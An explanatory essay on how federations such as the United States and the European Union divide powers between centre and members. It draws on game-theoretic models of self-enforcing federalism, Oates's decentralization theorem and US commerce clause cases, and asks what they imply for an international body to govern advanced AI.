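# Federal division of powers as a model for international institutions: evidence from the United States and the European Union

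## What a federal division of powers is, and why it is proposed as a model

A federal division of powers splits the authority to govern one territory between a common government and the governments of its parts, so that neither can take away the other's share. The United States, Canada, Switzerland, Germany and India work this way, as does the European Union in part. Roughly 40 per cent of the world's people live in federal countries. People who want an international body to control a dangerous technology often cite the American and European cases, because in both, self-governing states gave some powers to a common authority and kept the rest.

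### Unitary states, confederations and federations

Suppose an electric heater is found to catch fire. Somebody has to ban its sale, and somebody has to check that shops comply.

In a unitary state such as France or Japan, the national parliament passes the ban and national officials enforce it. Parliament may let regions or cities deal with product safety, but it can take that power back by passing another law.

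A confederation is a league whose central body depends on its member states to carry out and pay for its decisions. If delegates from the member states agree to ban a type of heater, which any one of them can often block, the agreement binds only the member governments. Each government must then pass its own ban and pay its own inspectors. If one government does nothing, its shops go on selling the heater, and the central body has no inspectors to send.

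In a federation, the central legislature can itself ban the heater if the constitution gives it power over product safety. The ban binds the shopkeeper directly, so central inspectors and courts can fine him even if his state's government opposes the ban. If the constitution leaves product safety to the member states, however, the common authority (the "centre") cannot ban the heater, and each state decides for itself.

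Real leagues are less clear-cut than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Federalism* (2003) lists six typical features of a confederation, and a league may have only some of them. Members may lawfully leave. The centre has only the authority they delegate to it, and they do not give up that authority permanently. They also keep a veto on many questions. Central decisions bind governments rather than citizens, and the centre has no taxes or elections of its own.

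It is tempting to put the three forms on a line from less to more centralised. The American economist Peter Aranson (1990), in *Federalism*, argued that this misses what is special about a federation. A government can hand out a great deal of authority and still be unitary, much as a company does with its divisions, so long as head office can recall it. Aranson called this "contingent decentralization". His example was the American city: the state government controls what a city may do and sometimes even where its boundaries run. In a federation the constitution fixes the shares, and the centre cannot change them because it finds another arrangement more convenient. (Aranson himself thought that the US Supreme Court had let the American division decay from the fixed kind into the revocable kind, so the label does not settle how a union works in practice.)

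Federations form in two ways. Some "hold together" a country that was once unitary, as in India and Belgium, usually to keep a region from leaving. Others "come together" when independent states pool certain powers for security or trade, as the American states and the Swiss cantons did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, founders of the second kind typically design the union to restrain the central government and to stop majorities from overriding a member. An international body could form only in the second way, because there is no world government to devolve power, so the United States and the EU are more relevant cases than Belgium.

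### Who holds which power, and at which level

Constitutional lawyers sort powers by who may use them. Only the central government may use exclusive powers. In the United States, for example, only Congress can declare war, and no state may coin money. Both levels of government may use concurrent powers, such as the power to tax income, which the federal government and most states use. When central law conflicts with a member state's law, central law usually displaces it, which American lawyers call preemption. Reserved powers are those that the founding document does not give to the central government, and they stay with the member states.

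The last category protects the members most. Its counterpart is the rule of conferral, under which the centre has only the powers that its founding document gives it. In the United States, Article I, Section 8 of the Constitution lists most of the centre's powers, and the Tenth Amendment reserves to the states or the people all powers that the Constitution neither delegates to the centre nor forbids to the states. Aranson described the original federal powers over domestic matters as "islands of authority in a sea of state and individual power". In defence and foreign relations, he described the states' powers as the islands.

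A federal division of powers differs from the separation of powers between branches of government, though the two often go together. Separation between branches is horizontal, meaning that it divides work among branches at the same level. Congress might ban the heater, for example, while an agency under the president inspects the shops and a court hears the manufacturer's complaint. The federal division is vertical and determines whether Congress or the state of Ohio may ban the heater. France has separate branches but no federal division. The two can overlap when member governments sit in a central body and vote on central laws, which happens only slightly in the United States today but is routine in the EU.

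### The two unions in outline

The United States began as a confederation. Under the Articles of Confederation, in force from 1781, each of the thirteen states had one vote in a single-chamber Congress, important decisions needed nine votes, and there was no separate executive or supreme court. Delegates instructed only to revise the Articles met in Philadelphia from May to September 1787 and instead wrote a new constitution, which took effect in 1789. Congress now makes federal law in two houses. Seats in the House of Representatives are allocated by population, and every state has two seats in the Senate. A president heads the executive, and the Supreme Court has final authority to interpret the Constitution. The fifty states have their own constitutions, legislatures, governors, courts and taxes. Amending the federal Constitution requires the consent of three quarters of the states, so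 neither Congress nor any single state can change the division of powers alone.

The EU rests on treaties between states. Six countries signed the first in 1951 to run their coal and steel industries jointly. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 created the Union under its present name, and 27 states now belong to it. The European Commission, whose members may not take orders from national governments, proposes laws and monitors how member states apply them. In most fields, a proposal must be approved by both the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 governments, and the European Parliament, which citizens elect directly. The Court of Justice in Luxembourg interprets the treaties, and every member state must agree to change them. For the heater, the EU institutions can write a rule for the whole market, and national inspectors will enforce it.

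### What kind of union the EU is

The split between central rules and national inspectors is one reason scholars disagree about what to call the EU. In *The European Union*, the American law professor Ernest Young starts with a test from the political scientist Jenna Bednar. She counts a system as federal if the centre cannot abolish the member territories, if each level has its own independent base of authority, such as separate elections, and if each level governs citizens directly and is sovereign in at least one field. The EU meets all three conditions. Young thinks this settles little, because the usual definitions are so broad. Carl Friedrich's requires only that groups unite around common objectives and otherwise keep their distinct character, so NATO and the World Trade Organization also count as federal under it.

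Other scholars, notably the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik, see the EU as an unusually successful international organisation that national governments set up and steer for their own purposes. Germany's constitutional court has taken a similar position. In 2009 it accepted the Treaty of Lisbon, the last big revision of the EU's rules, only because it found that the treaty had "decided against the concept of a European federal state". The classification has legal consequences, because if the court had read the treaty as creating such a state, Germany could not simply have ratified it.

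Young thinks both camps are right about different things. The EU's legal system looks federal. Its legislative powers are about as broad as those of Congress, and since the 1960s the Court of Justice has held that EU law applies directly inside the member states and overrides national law, although the treaties contained no clause to that effect. But the EU looks like a league in its resources and in the loyalty people feel to it. It employs about as many people as a city government, it can tax and spend very little, and most Europeans identify with their own country first.

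The European Union has an odd combination of a long list of subjects on which it can act and few means of acting, whereas the American Constitution of 1787 gave the central government the means to act on a fairly short list. Aranson held that the Constitution hardly changed the list of subjects. This understates the new power to regulate commerce between the states, but he was right that much of the change was in the addition of an executive, a robust power to tax and decisions by majority.

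In *The Foundations of New Europe*, Mario Draghi (2026), a former president of the European Central Bank, argues that Europe has federated on trade, competition, the single market and monetary policy, but still follows "the logic of confederation" in defence, foreign policy and fiscal matters. He advocates federating these areas too, though he concedes in *The Pragmatic Federalism Doctrine* that a true federation "would require political conditions that do not exist today".

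His division by subject is the most useful one here, whatever one thinks of his programme. The EU is good evidence about how states share power over a market, but much weaker evidence about how they might share power over weapons or anything else that governments come to treat as a matter of national security, because its members have mostly kept their vetoes in those areas.

### Why people look to these cases now

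Smoke from Ohio drifts over the states to its east. If Ohio alone decides how far to clean up its air, Aranson pointed out, it will clean up too little, since other people breathe much of the result. The economist's remedy is to move the decision up to a level that takes in everyone the harm reaches. (The remedy also works in reverse: if taxpayers across the nation must pay for Atlanta's buses, Atlanta will spend too much on buses.)

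Advanced AI seems to call for the same remedy on a larger scale, because a system built by a company in one country can do damage in another. At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, Prime Minister Mia Mottley agreed that an AI company should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the company's models in an emergency, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). But a kill switch would protect Barbados only after something had gone wrong, and her government has no say over how a foreign company tests its models before selling them.

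An authority able to stop a dangerous system anywhere in the world would itself be dangerous in the wrong hands. Opponents of the American Constitution had the same worry in 1787. They feared that the centre would gradually take over the powers of the states, and one of them, writing as "Brutus", doubted that so large a republic could avoid tyranny. James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, the Constitution's chief defenders, replied that a wicked scheme would spread less easily through a whole union than through a single state, and that two levels of government would protect people against abuse by either. On this argument, federalism is attractive as an international model because it offers a centre strong enough to deal with the common danger and, at least on paper, too limited to become a danger itself.

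The most ambitious attempt to apply the federal model to the whole world came in the 1940s. World federalists, including Albert Einstein, wanted the United Nations to change from a confederation into a federation, as the American states had done in 1787. According to Inkstick's *Manhattan Project Scientists Believed the Way We Get Out Alive*, atomic scientists imagined a world federation as the sole owner of nuclear weapons. Baratta's *The Politics of World Federation* reports that 111 members of the US House of Representatives sponsored a resolution for a "world federation" in 1949 and that the movement had 151,000 members in 22 countries in 1950, but the Cold War kept it from succeeding.

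AI has revived a more modest version of the question. On 23 November 2026, at the close of the Barbados summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to develop "within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing the risks of AI, with independent oversight, as The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported. He wants it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support for countries that need help implementing these. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) counts 135 leaders who raised concerns about AI at the 2026 General Assembly, up from three in 2017. But The Express Tribune called international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United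 States and China compete for the lead in AI, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

He described a confederation rather than a federation, since governments would agree on common measures and each would then carry them out at home. Independent oversight could go further, but only if the overseers could examine a company's models without first asking its government. The answers to three questions determine whether the world should attempt more than a confederation, and whether the American and European record is any guide.

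A federal division of powers may not be stable, because the centre can absorb its members' powers and members can ignore the centre or leave. The United States fought a civil war over secession, and the United Kingdom left the EU in 2020.

Speaking in Barbados, the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, complained that small states often get no chance to share their perspective on the rules that affect them. Giving each country one vote would address her complaint, but it is unclear whether this would be just, since each Barbadian would have several thousand times the voting weight of each Indian.

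This evidence may not transfer to a world body for AI. Thirteen neighbouring American republics formed one of these unions and a group of European democracies formed the other, whereas a world body for AI would need both the United States and China. The founders of both unions also divided power between governments, but much of the power over AI does not belong to any government. Guterres, quoted by allAfrica, says power is now moving from states "to a small number of companies and persons".

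## Why governments keep to the division, or break it

If the central government takes over a power that the constitution left to the states, or a state stops paying its share, no higher authority can step in. The division of powers lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that every government in the union has its own reasons to keep to it.

The American political scientist William Riker made this problem central to the study of federalism. In *Federalism: Origin, Operation, Significance* (1964), he described a federation as a bargain between politicians. Those who offer the bargain want to bring more territory or resources under a common government, usually to meet a military threat, but cannot or would rather not conquer their neighbours. Those who accept it give up some independence because they fear the same threat or hope to share in the gains. Riker thought a federation forms only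 if both sides have these motives. If the threat later passes, something else has to sustain the bargain.

In *Self-Enforcing Federalism* (2005), the political scientists Rui de Figueiredo and Barry Weingast take up the design problem that Riker emphasised. Founders must give the centre enough authority to provide common goods and police the members, but not so much that it can take the rest. De Figueiredo, McFaul and Weingast (2007), in *Constructing Self-Enforcing Federalism in the Early United States and Modern Russia*, call the two dangers the fundamental dilemmas of federalism. A centre that is too strong can overwhelm the states through encroachment, taking powers or resources beyond those it was given. A centre that is too weak cannot prevent states from shirking, or enjoying the union's benefits without doing their part.

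Measures that keep the central government from overpowering the states tend to make it easier for states to shirk their contributions, and vice versa. An army that can defend all the states against a foreign power can also march into any one of them. If the states keep their soldiers at home to prevent this, each has a reason to let the others supply the troops for the common defense.

### When states need no centre

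Some groups of states can cooperate without a centre. In an early draft of their article, de Figueiredo and Weingast (1997) used a game taken from the social scientists Jonathan Bendor and Dilip Mookherjee to find out which groups can.

Suppose n states share a common defence, and each decides every year whether to pay 1 towards it. Their payments produce b times as much benefit, which all n states share equally, including any that paid nothing. Since b is above 1, the states gain if everyone pays. But b is also below n, so a state gets back less than 1 from its own payment. A government that cares only about this year will therefore pay nothing.

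A government that expects to play again next year may not. Suppose that each state pays for as long as all the others have always paid, and that after a single default nobody ever pays again. Suppose too that a government values next year's benefits at d times this year's, where d (the discount factor) lies between 0 and 1. If everyone pays, each state gains b − 1 a year, and the whole stream of gains is worth (b − 1)/(1 − d) today. A state that shirks keeps its own payment and still collects its share of what the others paid, which is b(n − 1)/n, but it can do this only once. It will go on paying if

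(b − 1)/(1 − d) ≥ b(n − 1)/n.

Solving for n gives the size of the largest group that can hold together:

n* = b(1 − d)/(1 − bd).

This holds when bd is below 1. When bd is 1 or more, a group of any size can cooperate.

If b = 1.5 and d = 0.6, the top of the fraction is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 and the bottom is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the limit is six states. With six, each state gains 0.5 a year by paying, a stream worth 1.25. A shirker would collect 1.5 × 5/6, which is also 1.25, so it gains nothing by cheating. With seven states, the shirker would collect about 1.29, which is more than 1.25, and cooperation breaks down. A shirker collects more in a larger group because it loses its share of the benefit from its own missing payment, and that share is smaller when there are more states.

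Small changes in patience move the limit a great deal, so the number six has no significance of its own. At d = 0.5 only three states can cooperate, at d = 0.65 the limit is 21, and from two thirds upwards there is no limit. The direction of each effect, however, carries over to real unions. Cooperation without a centre is easier when governments are few and patient and have much to gain from it, so a danger that only a handful of states can create may call for a treaty rather than a federation.

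Two of the game's assumptions also make cooperation easier for the states. The first is that punishment is permanent. This is the harshest threat they could credibly make, so if it doesn't make them comply, no milder threat will. The second is that every state can see exactly who has paid.

Bednar (1997), in *Federalisms*, relaxed the second assumption. In her model each government chooses how fully to comply, from not at all to completely, and the others see only how well the union does overall, which also depends on luck. They can still limit cheating by agreeing on a threshold. If the union's results fall below it, everyone stops complying for a fixed number of years and then starts again. (The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter had used the same idea to explain how a cartel keeps prices up when no firm can see what the others produce.) But the governments must tolerate some cheating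 even in good years, and a run of bad luck can set off the punishment when nobody has cheated more than usual.

In Bednar's model, governments with identical interests can still come into conflict if they cannot see what the others are doing. She gave them identical interests because people usually blame the failure of federations on differences between regions, such as language or religion. She pointed out that these differences are often why a country chose to be federal, and that French and German speakers in Switzerland have governed themselves together peacefully. Diversity may still make conflict worse.

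### What a centre adds, and what it costs

A centre can collect the contributions, use them to provide common goods, and fine states that do not pay. Let z stand for the amount of power that the founders give it. A state's payoff in any year is then

b(z)x − k − f(z)m − c(z)s.

The first term is the benefit the state receives. For every 1 that the state pays in, the centre spends x on common goods for that state and keeps the rest, and each unit of spending produces b(z) in benefit. The second term, k, is the state's contribution, either 1 or 0. If the centre fines the state, m is 1 and the state loses f(z). If the state leaves the union, s is 1 and it loses c(z), its exit cost, which could be the cost of a war over secession or of whatever the state hands over to avoid one.

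All three functions rise with z. A centre that can call up the states' militias defends them better for the same money, but it can also use those militias against a state that tries to leave. de Figueiredo and Weingast assume that extra power improves productivity by less and less, while it increases exit costs by more and more. (Their 1997 draft treats the fine as a fixed number. It is more natural to let the fine grow with z, since a centre without courts or police cannot collect much.)

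Consider a state that is deciding whether to pay. Shirking saves it 1. If the centre detects a shirker with probability q, shirking also costs it q × f(z) on average. The state will pay only if

q × f(z) > 1.

A centre that catches half of all shirkers needs a fine of more than twice the contribution, and one that catches a tenth needs a fine of more than ten times the contribution. To collect that much from an unwilling state, the centre would need a police force or firm control of the state's finances, and it could use either to encroach on the state's powers.

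The model therefore predicts that central powers will last best where compliance is easy to monitor, because even a fairly weak centre can then stop shirking. Customs duties are easy to monitor, since importers and rival ports will soon know if one port charges less than it should. It is harder to monitor how zealously state inspectors look for dangerous heaters, because an office that finds none may be lazy or may have none to find. By the same reasoning, a world body for AI would need far less power if it could reliably monitor the computing that goes into advanced systems.

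Because the centre keeps the money from fines, its officials would like to fine every state, guilty or not. In the model, the states prevent this by threatening to stop paying altogether if the centre ever fines a state that has not been caught. The threat works only because all the states can see who has been caught. An inspectorate that reported in secret to the centre would remove this protection.

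### How much the centre has to give back

Suppose for now that a state loses nothing by leaving. Each state contributes 1 and receives bx, so it will stay only if x is at least 1/b. The centre keeps 1 − x from each state every year, which is worth (1 − x)/(1 − d) in the long run. It could instead seize the whole contribution, but only once, because the states would then leave. The centre will therefore never agree to return more than d, and the bargain can last only if x lies between 1/b and d.

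With the earlier numbers, no such x exists, because the states need at least 0.67 back and the centre would rather seize everything than return more than 0.6. A bargain is possible only if bd is at least 1, which is also the condition for any number of states to cooperate without a centre. So a centre that only collects money and hands back the same benefits is useless if states can already see who pays. To be useful, it must either catch shirkers whom the other states would miss or produce more benefit from each contribution.

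If it does the second and raises b from 1.5 to 2, the states need only 0.5 back, and the centre will return up to 0.6. If the centre tries to return less than 0.5, the states leave and the union disintegrates. If the states hold out for more than 0.6, the centre does better by taking everything, which is extraction. If the amount returned is between 0.5 and 0.6, both sides prefer to keep the bargain, and cooperation can last.

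Exit costs lower the least that a member will accept to (1 − c(1 − d))/b, because it will put up with a small loss every year to avoid a large one on leaving. If departing states have to pay their exit costs to the centre, the most that the centre will return also falls, to 1 − (1 − d)(1 + dc). In the table, b stays at 2 and d at 0.6.

| Exit cost | Least a member will accept | Most the centre will return | Member's best yearly gain |
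|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.48 | −0.04 |

In the middle row, an existing member will stay even if the centre returns only 0.45. The member then gets 0.90 in value for every 1 it pays, so it would have been better off never joining. In the bottom row, no state would join, because even the most generous return the centre could credibly promise would give members less than they paid, and they can work this out before they sign. People who want a strong centre will therefore be unable to recruit members if they make it too strong.

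The founders should stop increasing z when the gain in productivity no longer makes up for the loss of bargaining power. They will disagree about where that point is, because leaving is harder for some states than for others, and the centre can give those states less without losing them. de Figueiredo and Weingast suggest that small states are likely to find leaving harder, so Rhode Island would pay more than its share of the centre's upkeep and California less. If the states settle z by majority vote, they will choose the level preferred by the state in the middle. If the centre chooses z, it will set it as high as it can without driving away the state that would find it hardest to leave.

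This favours unions that "come together", because their future members write the rules. But the advantage lasts only as long as the members control exit costs (z). These can grow long after the founding without a vote, as firms build factories to serve the whole union and families settle across its internal borders.

### Agreeing on what counts as a violation

When b is 2 and leaving is free, any return between 0.5 and 0.6 can last, and the game does not determine which one the states will get. At 0.5 they gain nothing from the union, and the centre keeps half of what they pay. One state cannot change this by threatening to leave, because the centre would lose only one contribution. The states have to make the threat together, so they need to know in advance what would prompt all of them to make it.

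States can use a constitution to agree on when to walk out. De Figueiredo and Weingast add an opening stage in which the states vote on a trigger point, the lowest return they will tolerate before they all leave. The states choose 0.6, the highest return that the centre will pay rather than seize everything. Each state then gains 0.2 a year. The union as a whole is better off too, because money is worth twice as much when the centre spends it on common goods as when the centre keeps it.

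On this account, a clause such as the Tenth Amendment protects the states mainly by letting each know when the others will object. Clear rules do this better than vague ones. Everyone can recognise a breach of the rule that no state may coin money. But lawyers can argue for years about whether a federal law regulates commerce between the states, and meanwhile no state can be sure that the others see a violation. A centre that expands by small steps may never cross a line that all its members recognise, which is close to what "Brutus" feared in 1787.

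The centre can also divide its opponents. Since it can treat states differently, it may be able to take from a few and pay the rest enough not to object. A trigger protects those few only if the other states would sacrifice a good deal to defend them, perhaps because they expect to be next.

### Why no single safeguard is enough

A more basic difficulty with the trigger is that nobody would break up a union over a minor breach, and the centre knows it. Bednar (2008), in *The Safeguards of Federalism*, argues that retaliation between governments is too damaging to deter the small transgressions that are most common in federations, and that threats of it can quickly escalate. *The Robust Federation* (2009), her book that includes this chapter, examines how four groups of milder sanctions (structural, popular, political and judicial) can work in combination.

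Structural safeguards are part of the central government's design. The American founders split that government into branches that can block each other and gave every state two seats in the Senate. These safeguards slow federal encroachment, but they protect the states only if senators care more about their state's powers than about the policy they are voting on. They also do little about a state that shirks its obligations.

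One safeguard of the division is the electorate. In Federalist 46, James Madison told people who feared for the states that both levels of government answered to the voters, who would decide whether either could expand at the other's expense. The US Supreme Court was less confident in 1992, when it struck down a provision of a federal law that required states to take ownership of radioactive waste produced within their borders. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor reasoned that angry voters might punish the state politicians who had to carry out the law instead of the members of Congress who wrote it.

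In *Credit Assignment and Federal Encroachment*, Bednar asked why voters should need a court's help to enforce the division of powers, and concluded that elections can cause encroachment. In her model, voters re-elect a politician if their satisfaction with the results passes a threshold, whether or not the politician has respected the constitution. Bednar also assumes that the central government is worse at the states' work than at its own, so it has no legitimate reason to take that work over.

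Suppose voters require a score of 8. A national leader who sticks to national business expects to score 7, give or take half a point, and so is certain to lose. State business would bring an average of only 4, but luck matters much more there and could move the score by up to 6 points either way. If every score in that range is equally likely, the leader now has a one in six chance of passing 8. (The scores come from Bednar's example, and the ranges are made up to complete it.) The leader's chances improve further if the state government is competent, because the leader may be able to claim credit for its work.

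Strong leaders can have the opposite motive. They expect to win and want to reduce the risk of losing, so they may move into a predictable area of state policy, particularly one where the state government has done badly and cannot claim much of the credit. In the model, leaders who expect to only just clear the threshold have no electoral reason to encroach. Voters cannot tell from an encroachment whether a weak leader is gambling or a strong one is avoiding risk.

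In *The Populist Safeguards of Federalism*, Mikos disputes the common view among legal scholars that citizens push Congress to take over state matters and that the courts must therefore step in. He argues that popular demands on Congress need not end states' rights. Bednar's model is compatible with much of this, since elections do deter encroachment in a wide range of cases, but she claims that the remaining cases need some protection that does not depend on elections.

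Political parties are the third safeguard. A national party that needs its state branches to win elections has a reason not to undermine them, and state politicians who hope for national office have a reason not to damage the union. In *Designing Federalism* (2004), Mikhail Filippov, Peter Ordeshook and Olga Shvetsova argue that parties of this kind are the main support of a federation. Bednar finds the idea promising, but parties also want to win elections, and in her model that motive leads to encroachment.

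Courts do not have that motive, and they can be more precise. A voter has to accept or reject everything a government has done over several years, whereas a judge can strike down one clause of one law, as the Supreme Court did in the radioactive waste case. But judges who depend on the central government are poorly placed to restrain it, and even independent judges rely on others to carry out their rulings.

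Bednar argues that these safeguards strengthen one another because they differ in which breaches they cover, how severely they punish and when they fail. Voters will let a popular encroachment pass, but a court may stop it. If the centre ignores the court, voters, state governments and party leaders still learn from the ruling that the centre has exceeded its powers, which they need to know to act together. This partly addresses the problem of vague clauses, since a court can turn an argument about commerce into a yes or no.

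The safeguards should also let some changes through. In *Credit Assignment*, Bednar says that a healthy federation adjusts its division of powers as technology and public opinion change. A system that blocked every transfer of power to the centre would protect the states from encroachment but leave them stuck with an arrangement that no longer suited anyone.

### How realistic the models are

The models show that selfish governments can maintain a stable division of powers, and under what conditions. They do not establish that the United States or the EU has lasted for these reasons. There is no obvious way to measure b, d or c for a real union, and de Figueiredo and Weingast do not treat their own cases, which include the early United States and modern China, as conclusive. De Figueiredo and colleagues apply the argument to Russia in their 2007 article, suggesting that if the centre grows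 too strong, it can extract more from the regions until they no longer benefit from taking part. They see strong parallels with the United States under the Articles of Confederation.

Several of the games' assumptions are doubtful. In the games, the centre wants to keep as much as it can. This fits a government that can raise large taxes better than the EU institutions, which can tax and spend very little. If they encroach, they do so by making rules on subjects that the treaties left to the member states. A lost power cannot be measured as a fraction of a contribution, and governments may disagree about whether they have lost anything.

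The players in the model also know the benefits of the union and the cost of leaving it. Real founders have to estimate both, and their estimates may differ. A state that thinks the common danger is exaggerated will put b lower than its neighbours do, and they will think it is shirking when it refuses to pay. Fines and trigger points cannot settle this disagreement about the value of b.

Finally, the games hold preferences fixed whatever the founders choose. Critics who stress parties think that the shape of the union changes what politicians want. Riker himself held that the balance between the centre and the states follows the balance inside the parties, so a national party that controls its state branches will produce a dominant centre whatever the constitution provides. *The strength of a weak centre*, a comparison of pandemic politics in the EU and the United States, adds that the balance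 between the centre and the states can also affect the parties. A strong centre that can overrule a minority of states has less reason to compromise with them, and state politicians from the opposing party can build careers by fighting it. In the EU, no single party contest dominates, because each country has its own parties. Disputes there tend to divide net contributors from net recipients.

If this is right, increasing z raises productivity and exit costs but also makes control of the centre more valuable. Some state governments may then welcome encroachment when their own party is in charge, in which case a plan for all the states to resist together would fail. *Federalism and the Limits of Subnational Political Heterogeneity* similarly disputes the hope that federalism can protect democracy in the states from an authoritarian centre, drawing partly on how ancient and early modern empires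 controlled their territories.

Other critics emphasise shared identity. Riker suggested that the most important condition for a stable federation might be that citizens transfer their loyalty from their state to the union. In her 1997 paper, Bednar objected that this explains little unless we know what creates and destroys that loyalty. She quoted Madison, who blamed the weakness of the Articles on "a mistaken confidence" in the good faith of the state legislatures. She has recently given identity a larger role. *Can federalism help overcome polarization*, from the Ford School of public policy at the University of Michigan, reports her saying that whether federalism reduces polarisation depends partly on whether citizens keep "multiple, overlapping identities" instead of purely partisan ones.

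The common market has lasted for decades without much loyalty to Europe. This is awkward for the view that loyalty comes first, and it fits the idea that governments stay because they benefit. But because members have kept vetoes, the EU's record doesn't show whether self-interest alone would hold a union together if the centre could overrule a government on its own security.

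## Which powers the centre holds, and who decides their limits

To tell when the centre has exceeded its powers, member governments need a written statement of those powers and someone to decide what it means when they disagree.

### What an economist would centralise

The American economist Wallace Oates proposed the best-known rule for assigning powers in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972). His decentralization theorem applies to public services that benefit only the residents of the region providing them and cost the same whichever level of government runs them. If each regional government provides what its own residents want, the regions will do at least as well as a centre that provides the same amount everywhere. The theorem implies that the centre should take over a task only when it has important effects across regional borders.

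Suppose two regions limit factory smoke on a scale of strictness from 0 to 10. Left alone, North would choose 7 and South 3. Each region's loss from a rule it dislikes is the square of the distance between the rule and its own choice, so a rule twice as far away is four times as bad. If each region decides for itself, neither has this loss. A central rule of 5, halfway between them, is 2 away from each region's choice, so each loses 2² = 4.

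The regions may still want the central rule, because smoke drifts between them. If drifting smoke does harm worth 6 to each region when they decide separately, and the central rule would prevent it, each region ends up 2 better off. If the harm is only 3, each ends up 1 worse off. Central provision benefits the regions only if it prevents cross-border harm worth more than 4 to each.

The more regions disagree, the more harm centralisation must prevent to be worthwhile. When their preferences differ by D, each region loses D²/4 from centralising. Centralisation must therefore prevent harm worth more than 1 to each region if they are 2 apart, and more than 16 if they are 8 apart. A union of similar states can therefore centralise some matters that a more varied union should leave to its members.

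The wind may also blow only one way. If South's smoke costs North 10 and North's smoke costs South nothing, the central rule leaves North 6 better off and South 4 worse off. Together the regions gain 2, but South will refuse the rule unless North pays it at least 4.

The theorem assumes that the centre must treat every region alike. Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024), in *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century*, concede that uniform provision within a jurisdiction is "not entirely realistic" but consider it a useful approximation. The assumption matters a good deal in the smoke example. If the centre sets 5 as a minimum and lets North keep its stricter rule, North loses nothing, and the total cost of the central rule falls from 8 to 4. The centre could also leave the decision to the regions and pay part of the cost. If a third of the benefit from a region's clean-up goes to its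 neighbours, a central grant covering a third of the cost gives that region the right incentive to do more.

Economists have tested the rule in fuller models. Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate (2003) let people within each region disagree too, and as Agrawal and colleagues report, they still found that local provision is better when spillovers are weak and central provision when they are strong. But in a model by Dietmar Wellisch (1993), two communities pay each other to prevent unwanted migration, and these payments also deal with the spillovers, so the communities need no centre. *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (2007) describes a case in which stronger spillovers make the centre less useful. If regions spend more on their own than they would under central control, their residents also gain more from one another's spending as spillovers grow.

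The rule does not give founders a list of powers. *Assignment of responsibilities and fiscal federalism* points out that one country may treat a service as local while another treats it as national.

### Two ways of writing the list

Article I, Section 8 of the US Constitution lists the subjects on which Congress can act, including taxes, borrowing, coinage, armies, commerce "among the several States" and about a dozen others. Its last clause lets Congress pass all laws "necessary and proper" for carrying out these powers. The Articles of Confederation had reserved to the states every power not "expressly" delegated to Congress. When the first Congress under the new Constitution drafted the Tenth Amendment, it voted down a motion to add the word "expressly", which left room for implied powers.

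The EU treaties sort the powers that member states have conferred on the EU into three categories. In areas of exclusive competence, such as customs duties, only the EU may make law. In areas of shared competence, such as the internal market, the environment and consumer protection, member states may legislate until the EU does, and EU law then preempts theirs. In supporting areas such as education and culture, the EU may fund and coordinate national efforts but may not harmonise national laws.

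Outside its exclusive areas, the EU must also satisfy the principle of subsidiarity. Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union, quoted in the European Parliament's *Application of the Treaty provisions related to the principles of subsidiarity* (2025), allows the EU to act only if member states cannot sufficiently achieve a measure's aims themselves and the EU can achieve them better because of the measure's "scale or effects". Article 5(4) adds proportionality, which bars a measure from going further than its aims require. Congress faces no subsidiarity test, so it may act on a subject within its power over commerce even when the states could manage it themselves.

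Subsidiarity resembles Oates's rule but has a weakness that his rule does not. Article 5(3) starts from the aims of the proposed law, which the EU institutions choose. If they decide that the aim is a single rule across Europe, member states acting separately can never achieve it.

In June 2026, Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta advised the Court of Justice on a case brought by members of the French National Assembly. They had asked the court to annul a 2024 law that obliges EU states to help other member states under migratory pressure, partly by relocating asylum seekers. No national parliament had used this kind of action before, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Ćapeta* (2026). Ćapeta argued that harmonisation is a tool and should never be the goal of a law, so the court should require, for each law, a specific explanation of why the EU needs to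 act. She found the explanation for the asylum law sound and proposed that the court dismiss the case.

She would also limit what national parliaments can raise in such cases. She would admit only one of the Assembly's five claims, that member states could have handled the problem better themselves. In her view, subsidiarity does not cover the Assembly's arguments that the EU had no power to pass the law, that the scheme would cost too much and that relocation was not useful. Her opinion does not bind the judges.

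The court has been stricter when lawmakers cannot show their evidence. In October 2024 it annulled a rule requiring trucks in international transport to return to a base in their company's home country every eight weeks. The European Commission's *Annual Report 2024 on the application of the principles of subsidiarity* (2025) explains that the Parliament and the Council had added the rule during negotiations and could not identify the information they had relied on. The court therefore did not have to decide whether the rule was proportionate. Judges can check whether lawmakers had evidence for a rule much more easily than they can decide whether the EU or its member states are better placed to regulate trucks.

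### How broad powers grew

In 1941 Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer, planted 23 acres of wheat when federal rules allowed him about 11. He intended to use much of the crop on his own farm, and the government fined him $117. Filburn argued that wheat eaten by his own animals was not commerce among the states. In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It reasoned that one farmer's extra wheat made no difference to the national price, but if many farmers grew their own, they would buy less and the price would fall. After that decision, Congress could regulate almost any local activity by adding up its effects across the country.

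The Court did not strike down another law for exceeding the commerce power until *United States v. Lopez* (1995), which concerned a federal ban on guns near schools. The government argued that guns near schools affected the economy because they led to violent crime, which raises insurance costs and harms education, and poorly educated workers are less productive. The Court rejected this argument by five votes to four because it would have let Congress regulate anything. Congress passed the ban again the next year but limited it to guns that had moved in interstate commerce or otherwise affected it, a condition that nearly all guns meet.

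*NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) followed a similar course. A federal law required most Americans to buy health insurance or pay a penalty. Five justices concluded that Congress could not use its commerce power to make people buy something. But Chief Justice John Roberts, one of the five, joined the other four justices in upholding the penalty as a tax. Limiting one federal power does little to protect the states if the centre can get the same result by using another.

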